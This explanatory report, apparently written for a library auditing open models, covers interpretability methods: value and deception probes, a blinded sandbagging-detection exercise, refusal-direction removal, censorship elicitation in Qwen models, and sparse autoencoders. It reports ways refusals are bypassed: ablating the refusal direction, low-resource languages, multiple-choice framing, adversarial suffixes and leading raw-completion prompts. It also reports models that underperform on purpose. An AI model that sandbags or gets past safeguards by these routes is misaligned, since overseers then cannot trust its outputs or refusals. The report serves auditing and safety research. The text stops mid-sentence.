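To show that behaviour depends on the representation, the auditor has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The text should stay coherent, and steering with a random direction of the same length should not have the same effect. Yu and colleagues shifted moral judgements predictably by steering. *BACH-V* (2026) had mixed results with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model. Its probes detected values in abstract and concrete material, but steering changed the model's answers only when concrete material was involved.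 In the wholly abstract test, the average probability stayed near 50 per cent however strongly the researchers steered.

Successful steering shows only that a direction can affect behaviour when someone adds it to the model's activations. To find out whether it affects behaviour in normal use, the auditor should also remove the direction and check whether the model's ordinary answers change.

Whether a model holds a value is mostly a question about its conduct. It should favour the same things across wordings, topics and situations, including when it has to give up something else to do so. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on a large scale. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, with each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome a utility,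 a score for how much the model favours it, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the activations for a single outcome. In larger models, these probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

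The probes add little for an auditor here, because Mazeika and colleagues trained them on the models' choices and so had to measure the preferences first. They obtained one of their most disturbing results without internal access, from the choices of GPT-4o, a closed model. Those choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly. The library could look for hidden favouritism in the same way, by having a model make hundreds of small choices between databases or publishers.

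A preference probe may also detect something other than preference. If a model prefers maths problems, for example, a probe could predict its choices just by recognising maths. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post about Google's Gemma 3 27B, proposes changing what the model prefers and checking whether the probe's score changes with it. The scores did so when a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, shifted Gemma's preferences. Steering along the probe direction had a weak but statistically significant effect on the model's choices.

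If a system prompt can shift a model's preferences, the library should audit the model with the system prompt it plans to use. The library should also test the task it cares about. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that models' consistent preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no evidence that preferences affected how well they performed complex tasks as agents.

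### How many flags are correct

Suppose the library has a well-tested probe and runs it on 10,000 replies, 50 of which breach the library's values. The probe catches 80 per cent of the breaches and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other replies:

correct flags = 0.80 × 50 = 40

false flags = 0.01 × 9,950 ≈ 100

Only about 40 of the 140 flags (29 per cent) are correct. Fair replies are so much more common than breaches that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

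The probe is still useful if a librarian reads what it flags. The 140 flagged replies include 40 breaches, while 140 replies chosen at random would include fewer than one on average. The other ten breaches are among the 9,860 replies the probe did not flag.

The number of flags is much less informative if nobody reads the flagged replies. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.4 per cent, a model with no breaches will also produce about 140 flags. To tell a rate of 1.4 per cent from one of 1 per cent, the library would need a few thousand replies that it already knows are fair and that resemble the replies its users get.

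### Deception probes in a blinded exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports how well auditors did with probes when they did not know which models were sandbagging. Sandbagging means that a model performs worse on a test than it can. The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a team of three or four auditors had to identify those two.

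The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models until a second phase of 80 person-hours. The table gives the probability they assigned to sandbagging at the end of each phase.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
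| Oak | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They wrongly suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, which was sandbagging, as the only model fit for deployment. With training, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but missed Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half of the five right on average. The percentages may exaggerate how sure the auditors were, because the rules required at least 90 per cent on each sandbagging model to win.

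The auditors would have done somewhat better in the first phase if they had relied more on their probes. They had trained the probes on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. (Other researchers have tried truthfulness probes on censored Qwen models.) Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tests, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. But the auditors based their verdicts mainly on transcripts and prompting.

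They were cautious because they could not be sure that the probes had learned to detect deception, and because some harmless habits of wording also produced high scores. Maple's scores looked suspicious next to those from a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when later analysis used a larger and more varied set. The library's false-alarm rate is uncertain for the same reason, since whether an honest model looks deceptive depends on the choice of comparison texts.

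In one check that worked well, the auditors told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's score rose. The score did not rise for Oak, so they ignored that probe, and later analysis confirmed that it could not detect Oak's sandbagging. The library could check a slant probe just as easily by instructing the model to write slanted answers.

Training was the most effective method in the exercise. The auditors fine-tuned a model on a single transcript in which a stronger model solved one of the test problems correctly, then retested it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed its sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak was sandbagging, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. However, the same training raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on a science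 test, which helped keep it under suspicion. A single demonstration removed the sandbagging in every case, but a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The final exercise had only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't provide reliable error rates, and both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B. The success of training may also not carry over to values, because the test problems had correct answers to demonstrate, while a fair account of a famine can take many forms. Fine-tuning a model on one such account might simply teach it to be fairer.

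## The refusal direction and what it says about a model's limits

A model's refusals are easier to study than its slant, because researchers can provoke a refusal with a harmful request and often recognise it from its first words. A library wants the model to refuse to help with a fraud but to answer a question about a famine. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls refusal in a range of open chat models. Later experiments have shown that this finding holds in some cases but not in others.

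### Thirteen chat models from 2024

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their contrast sets paired harmful requests, such as for help with phishing or break-ins, with harmless ones, such as for help with a speech or the syntax of a sentence. They chose the direction whose removal reduced refusals most, considering only directions that caused refusals when added and left the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged when removed.

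They then ran two tests on new requests. When they removed the direction, every model refused fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests that they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The table gives figures from HarmBench, a separate set of 159 harmful requests. Each figure is the percentage of requests that the model carried out, according to a classifier.

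| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The Llama 2 models still resisted most harmful requests after the direction was removed when given their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. So one direction did not account for everything that kept these models from complying.

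The change reduced the models' general ability only slightly. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

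Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and warned that it might really represent harm or danger.

### Measuring how close a topic comes to refusal

An auditor can take readings of refusal without changing the model. One reading needs only the logits. Most of these models begin a refusal with one of a few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so the auditor adds up the probabilities of those tokens to get P and calculates the log-odds:

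refusal score = ln(P / (1 − P))

If P is 0.9, the score is 2.2. If P is 0.5, the score is zero, and if P is 0.01, it is −4.6.

The other reading is the cosine similarity between an activation and the refusal direction, which is the activation's score along the direction divided by the activation's length. It equals 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The reading is useful only if it tracks what the model writes, so Cyberey and Evans (*Steering the CensorShip*, 2025) chose their direction partly by how well scores along it correlated with refusals in the output.

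The library could run its old enquiries through the model, rank them by either reading, and have a librarian check the answers to the few hundred that rank highest. The list should include questions the model refuses outright and questions it answers but might refuse if they were worded slightly differently.

The library would need to keep the enquiries in their original form, because a question's format can greatly change the reading. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as open questions and as multiple choice. Open questions that the model refused in most of ten attempts had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions of these questions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. Plainly harmful requests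 scored 0.34.

The model almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. When the researchers disabled ten attention heads that help it choose a letter, the probability of a refusal token rose from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, so choosing a letter seems to suppress refusal somewhat. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Political questionnaires often use multiple choice too, so a model that picks an option on one may still refuse when a library user asks the same question in a sentence.

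### Political refusals and safety refusals

If political and safety refusals share a direction, a library can't easily correct the political refusals without weakening the safety ones. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared the two directions in open models. The political direction came from 24 questions on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched controls, and the safety direction came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In models from three labs, the directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.05. In a model from a fourth lab, they nearly coincided in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.93. An auditor therefore has to measure the overlap separately for each model.

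Steering gives a more direct test than comparing angles. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) steered an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model away from refusing sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Its political refusals fell from 92 to 24 per cent, and it still refused 99 per cent of harmful requests. The same method also weakened safety in two 4-billion-parameter models, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 78 per cent in one and from 99 to 55 per cent in the other.

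García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models compress all refusals into similar representations. The way they calculated the direction also mattered. When they used a plain difference of means from questions about China, safety refusals fell to 81 per cent even in the large model. They got a better result with more varied examples and a formula that gives less weight to directions along which ordinary answers vary widely. If steering disturbs both kinds of refusal, the auditor may therefore have a poor direction. Even with the better direction, the large model's score on engineering questions fell from 77 to 68 per cent.

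A model can also avoid a political subject without refusing. Frank found that one model family's refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while its answers rose to the top of a scale for steering readers towards the official narrative. An AI judge scored the answers, and such judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so the exact level is uncertain. An auditor who measured only refusals would conclude that the family had become more open. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models deflected in 23 per cent of Chinese-language political answers, for instance by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) excludes selective framing and historical revisionism from its study because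 they do not appear as refusals.

### One mechanism or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. Their program adjusted a direction until adding it caused refusals and removing it ended them without changing answers to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. For example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a two-dimensional refusal cone, then (0.6, 0.8) also controls refusal. The Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models had cones of up to five dimensions, although the directions worked less reliably in cones with more dimensions.

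All these directions might act on the same mechanism. Even when two directions were at right angles, removing one weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several that still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-of-means direction. A model can thus have several partly separate ways of refusing, even if removing one direction is enough to end most refusals.

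The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of the directions at high strength made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the wording of the refusals depended on which direction was added. For instance, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human.

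Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. In a shared pool of refused requests, removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, while most single-category directions reversed fewer than a quarter. The safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its strong effect in the first test. A library worried about refusals on contested history should calculate a direction from refusals of that kind, because one calculated from refused requests for phishing emails may not detect them.

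Refusing a request is separate from representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, based on activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of harm. With some jailbreak prompts, the activations marked the request as harmful but the model complied. When a model complies with a harmful request, an auditor can use this distinction to find out whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

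### Other languages and written reasoning

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful English requests into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction calculated from English raised compliance in all of them, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The same mechanism apparently produces refusals in many languages, but it does not always activate. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of the harmful requests in English, 29.2 per cent in Korean and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. The researchers found that activations for harmful and harmless requests were often poorly separated in languages other than English.

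Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The unmodified model complied with 24.7 per cent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik. Adding the English direction lowered compliance in Tajik only to 43 per cent. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had little or no effect even in their own language, presumably because the model refused too rarely there for the averages to capture refusal. An auditor needs clear examples of a behaviour to find its direction, and in some languages there are hardly any.

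Many newer open models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse can form during that reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several lines of reasoning for each request from four such models, then several answers from each line. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed much more than answers to the same request overall. In one model, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether the model refused, even when the alternative sentences meant almost the same thing. Removing a refusal direction still increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in older chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent, whereas the scores of the 2024 models barely fell.

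In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the refusal direction from that of the written reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they steered the model away from refusal, it complied with 39 per cent of the requests if it kept its original reasoning, 70 per cent if it had no reasoning, and 94 per cent if it could write new reasoning under steering. The unsteered model complied with 48 per cent when given that new reasoning. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on the written reasoning, and an auditor who reads only activations will miss that influence.

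Yang and colleagues also checked the usual shortcut of detecting refusals by counting phrases such as "I'm sorry". In 50 answers they had labelled by hand, this method detected only 36 per cent of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84 per cent.

### Whether removal shows that a value is shallow

There is a good case that if refusal is so easy to remove, the model never held the value very deeply. Anyone with the weights can make the change, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that it would cost under five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The altered chat models kept nearly all their other abilities, so refusal was not closely tied to the rest of what they did. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed how their activations represented harm. The models still represented the harm, but this no longer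 led them to refuse. If holding a value means acting on such recognition, the original models held this one only weakly.

The case against starts from the unmodified model, which is the one people use. A library's users can send the model text but can't edit its activations. In the HarmBench test, the unmodified Llama 2 70B carried out none of the harmful requests, and removing the refusal direction doesn't change that result. Steering can also change many other things about a model, including its political slant, and few people would call a disposition unreal because someone with full control of the model can switch it off.

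Removing the refusal direction also does little to distinguish models whose refusals are dependable in ordinary use from models whose refusals are fragile. Refusals fell in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Suppose that removal succeeds in 95 per cent of models with fragile refusals and 90 per cent of models with dependable ones. The likelihood ratio of a success is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so a success should hardly change an auditor's opinion. A failure would be more informative in this example, with a ratio of 0.05 / 0.10, or one half, but only if the auditor could rule out a badly chosen direction.

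The inference is sound if "shallow" means that refusal offers little protection against people who modify the weights. It is a weak prediction of how the model will behave at an enquiry desk, and tests that leave the model unchanged give better evidence of that. Llama 3.1 8B answered harmful requests in Yoruba, and it answered multiple-choice versions of questions it had refused in open form. Arditi and colleagues also found that adding a particular string of characters to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B almost to its level on harmless ones. Because a user can cause these failures by typing, they show that refusal can be shallow in ordinary use.

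A library that runs the model on its own computers controls who can alter it, so the fact that refusals can be removed matters most if the library later fine-tunes the model itself. Arditi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless, so the library should repeat its tests afterward. For a value audit, removing refusals is more useful as a way to see what a model would write if it answered. Researchers have used altered Qwen models this way, questioning them on censored subjects.

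## Censored Qwen models questioned with and without internal access

In the word-game and gender experiments, researchers planted the secrets, and a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by studying models that Chinese companies had already released. When users ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, though the same model sometimes answers the same question correctly. The researchers used the same questions to test prompting, steering and fine-tuning, so their results show fairly directly what access to the weights added.

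### Ninety questions with known answers

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the Great Leap Forward, Tibet, Falun Gong and Hong Kong. They put every question to Qwen3-32B five times, had another model score the replies for accuracy, and kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They used 10 to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

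A false reply scored close to 0 and a refusal scored 50, so the questions with the lowest average scores were those that drew false replies. Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4 per cent of the time in the final test. The researchers expect that removing the refusal direction would easily have beaten the other methods on questions that the model always refuses, so the ranking of methods depends partly on which questions were tested. The error rates cover roughly the worst tenth of the questions and would be lower for the topics as a whole.

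To get reference facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers these questions freely. They split the answers into single claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This produced over 1,500 facts. One is that police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 for helping to draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. Because language models both supplied and checked the facts, a mistake both models make could have been kept as a fact.

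The study tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, sampling ten replies per question for each method. Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and marked whether the reply stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. The researchers also pooled the ten replies and counted a fact as recovered if more replies stated it than contradicted it, so one mention was enough if no other reply contradicted it. The honesty score is closer to what a library user would experience, while the pooled figure measures what a persistent auditor could extract.

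### What each kind of access recovered

The table shows the average honesty score and the percentage of facts recovered from ten replies.

| Method | What the auditor controls | 32B honesty | 32B facts | 8B honesty | 8B facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary question | text | 42.8 | 68.8 | 17.2 | 26.5 |
| system prompt asking for honesty or neutrality | text | 52.3 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 26.9 |
| 16 worked examples | text | 66.1 | 85.9 | 25.8 | 49.7 |
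| prefilled reply | exact input | 53.4 | 77.4 | 23.1 | 36.7 |
| prefilled user message | exact input | 37.9 | 53.6 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| raw completion | exact input | 62.9 | 85.1 | 34.8 | 60.9 |
| steering towards honesty | activations | 59.5 | 84.9 | 25.9 | 39.5 |
| refusal direction removed | weights | 55.2 | 85.7 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| honesty fine-tuning | weights | 52.0 | 77.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0 for honesty and recovered 97.8 per cent of the facts, which is unsurprising because the facts came from its own answers.

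The best method for the larger model used only text. The researchers placed 16 general-knowledge questions before the test question, with correct answers the model had written earlier. Steering and removing the refusal direction recovered about as many facts, but individual replies were less honest. The examples probably didn't work mainly by encouraging honesty, because unrelated chat in the same position also raised the score noticeably. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may have less effect in longer conversations.

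For raw completion, without the chat template, the most effective prompt was a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question, followed by a comment that a more objective system would have answered differently and then the label "Unbiased AI:". This prompt is leading, and a model might respond with criticism of China whether or not the criticism is true. The reference facts offer some protection because vague criticism does not match specific claims. A library without a list of such facts would have to check the completions itself.

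Having the model write the user's next message worked well in the earlier experiments with planted secrets, but here it lowered the honesty scores of both models. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then answered it with another censored reply.

After the refusal direction was removed, the smaller model's refusals fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent, but the share of its replies that contradicted a reference fact rose from 45.4 to 57.8 per cent. The larger model's honesty score rose by 12 points. Turning every refusal from a zero into a perfect answer would have added only 6 points, so other replies must have improved too. Removing the direction may not account for all of these changes, because the researchers used publicly available versions of the models that had also been lightly fine-tuned to repair damage.

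The researchers steered the model with the difference between its average activations when told to be accurate and when told to be inaccurate. One steered reply shows why they needed an honesty score as well as a count of facts. Asked what happened to Liu Xiaobo's relatives after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, the model stated nine reference facts and contradicted none. But it misnamed Liu's wife, Liu Xia, and the reply scored only 20 for honesty.

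Fabrication was far worse when Frank tried to remove a direction for politically sensitive subjects from Qwen3-8B. The model stopped refusing, but 39 per cent of its replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1 per cent were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with the direction. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed. Frank subtracted the activation's component along the direction between 2 and 20 times, although subtracting it once is enough to remove it. At a strength of 8, a component of 2 becomes 2 − 8 × 2 = −14, which is far in the opposite direction. Three other models did not substitute wrong events, but their accuracy rose only from 15 of 32 replies to 17.

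On the smaller model, honesty fine-tuning produced the largest gain, raising the share of facts recovered from 26 to 73 per cent. The training conversations begin with a system prompt, which sometimes encourages deception, and a reply from the assistant. The user then asks, "Was your previous response fully honest and unbiased?" The researchers trained the model only on the truthful assessment that follows. Qwen3-32B generated the conversations, none of which concerned the censored topics, so the training could not have taught the model the missing facts.

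Why this training worked is less clear. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made replies more truthful, but training on the same instructions with answers from DeepSeek did not. Further training may undo some of the censorship, or the original Alpaca answers may have moved the model towards different values. Opinions that appear only after fine-tuning may therefore be new.

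Sparse autoencoders gave no clear benefit. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on ordinary web text and chat, and excluded the censored subjects from the examples used to label features, so that the answers would not appear in the labels. A question about how Falun Gong practitioners organise protests activated a feature for handing out leaflets, which was a useful hint, but most features only reflected words already in the model's input.

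### Asking a model to judge its own replies

An auditor could also leave the replies as they are and try to identify the false ones. Casademunt and colleagues tested this on replies from the unaltered models. They counted a reply as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, stated more than half the facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated no more than half the facts. They excluded replies that met neither definition, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

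The simplest detector was a prompt that showed the model a question and the model's own reply, described the reply as another model's, and asked whether the reply was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The table gives the percentages of untruthful and truthful replies that each detector flagged.

| Detector | 32B untruthful | 32B truthful | 8B untruthful | 8B truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8 | 6.1 | 99.1 | 6.5 |
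| same model, told that another model wrote the reply | 80.9 | 8.3 | 95.5 | 29.0 |
| same model, asked to confess | 77.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| probe | 85.7 | 43.0 | 68.7 | 3.2 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful replies flagged and the share of truthful replies passed. Qwen3-32B scored (80.9 + 91.7) / 2 = 86.3 per cent when judging its own replies, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 91.8. The smaller model scored 83.2 per cent against GPT-4.1 mini's 96.3, although its false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 9 points because it gave so few truthful replies. Asking for a confession was much less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. Honesty fine-tuning slightly improved the smaller model's judgement of replies attributed to another model, but made the larger model's judgement worse.

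The probes reached 71.3 per cent on the larger model and 82.7 per cent on the smaller one. The researchers trained them on pairs of identical true statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. A probe takes less computation to run than a detector that has to write an answer, which could matter if the library wants to screen every reply. But as in the sandbagging exercise, the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the comparison texts. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, yet the larger model's probe flagged 43 per cent of truthful replies to sensitive questions.

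Self-classification needs only text, so here too the weights added little. But success at it doesn't prove that a model knows the facts, because many of the false replies praise the government in stock official phrases, which a model could recognise as biased without knowing what really happened.

### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried raw completion and the 16 examples on three much more capable open models. Raw completion raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 15 to 83, that of MiniMax-M2.5 from 27 to 77, and that of Qwen3.5-397B from 27 to 76. The examples raised the scores to 77, 75 and 51, respectively. These gains are larger than any in the two smaller Qwen models.

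The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning on the three models because of their size. The results therefore show that prompting still works on stronger models, but not whether internal methods would have worked better. An auditor with the same hardware limits could not make that comparison either, even though the weights are free to download.

### Censorship in current Chinese models

More recent tests suggest that censorship remains common in Chinese open models but varies greatly between them. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of questions in several languages and found more mixed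 results. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed documented abuses.

Frank's human reviewers saw a similar contrast in older models answering in Chinese. They found official propaganda in 94 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies and in none of GLM-4-9B's, 88 per cent of which were accurate. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

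In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and released a version with the censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. According to the report's Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a language model judged that the original censored 98 of 113 replies to sensitive questions in Chinese, and that the altered version censored 4. Interpretic did not say which model did the judging, and anoni.net found no independent replication. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer can still be wrong.

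The Chinese edition also describes a test for hidden favouritism. Another company, Hirundo, had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for different clients, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks could break into 70 per cent of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo highlighted the task with the clearest gap among 11 tasks, so the result may exaggerate the problem. It also can't show whether anyone intended the difference.

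An auditor's choice of questions can hide or exaggerate censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusals in 2.5 per cent of DeepSeek's English responses and 2.7 per cent of its Chinese ones. These rates were low because the prompts covered many social issues, while the refusals clustered on Chinese political subjects. Frank compared refusal rates on Chinese subjects and parallel Western ones. The gap for Kimi K2 was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but only 9 points with 32 of each.

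Matched questions can show what a refusal depends on. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compared requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Models from Chinese developers refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to help people organise more often than requests to express political opinions, even when the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government.

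Running the downloaded weights lets an auditor see what the model writes on topics where a company's online service may return only an error. When *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's API, the service answered some of them with an error message about risky content, so an auditor couldn't tell what the model would have written. A library that runs the weights itself tests only the model, which is also what its users will get.

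### Knowledge, training and values

For the two Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, silence on a censored subject was weak evidence that the model didn't know about it. The smaller model revealed most of the reference facts after training on unrelated conversations, and the larger one revealed 69 per cent of them when asked ten times. The summary of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) nevertheless says that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The models may still not know some of the facts they didn't reveal, as their wrong names for Liu Xiaobo's relatives suggest. Auditors can confirm that a model knows a fact by recovering it, but they can't conclude from a failed attempt that the model doesn't know it.

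The evidence that developers trained the models to suppress these facts is strong but indirect. The errors consistently favour the official account, and Chinese regulations require companies to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. But a model could have picked up official phrases from state media in its pretraining text. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* notes that models of different origins differ in training data and design as well as regulation. An auditor would need to put the same questions to the base checkpoint to separate these causes.

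A model can also recognise a sensitive subject without censoring it. Probes on Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, could distinguish political questions from controls, but Frank found that the model refused none of the political questions in English and only 6 per cent in Chinese.

The ordinary answers are enough for the library's decision. Historians marking the unaltered Qwen3-32B's replies to the test questions could have discovered without the weights that 37 per cent contradicted at least one reference fact. Showing that the model contains the correct facts is useful for a different reason, because it means the fault may be repairable without teaching the model any history. The repair would probably be incomplete, since 21 per cent of the replies contradicted a reference fact even with the 16 examples in place.

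## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and other public sparse autoencoders

An auditor has to think of a concept and collect examples of it before building a probe or finding a refusal direction. The library wanted to look inside a model mainly to find slants that nobody thinks to test for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may help, because it sorts activations into thousands of features without anyone specifying which concepts matter. Good SAEs are expensive to train, so most auditors use ones that companies and researchers have published for particular models.

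### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes an activation x from one place in a model and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction of length one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first gives every feature a score, and the rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds up the results, plus a constant. One published SAE for Qwen3-8B rebuilds activations of 4,096 numbers from a dictionary of about 65,000 features, at most 50 of which are active at any token.

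There are two common sparsity rules. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and keeps only the scores above it, so the number of active features varies from token to token. With JumpReLU, training minimises

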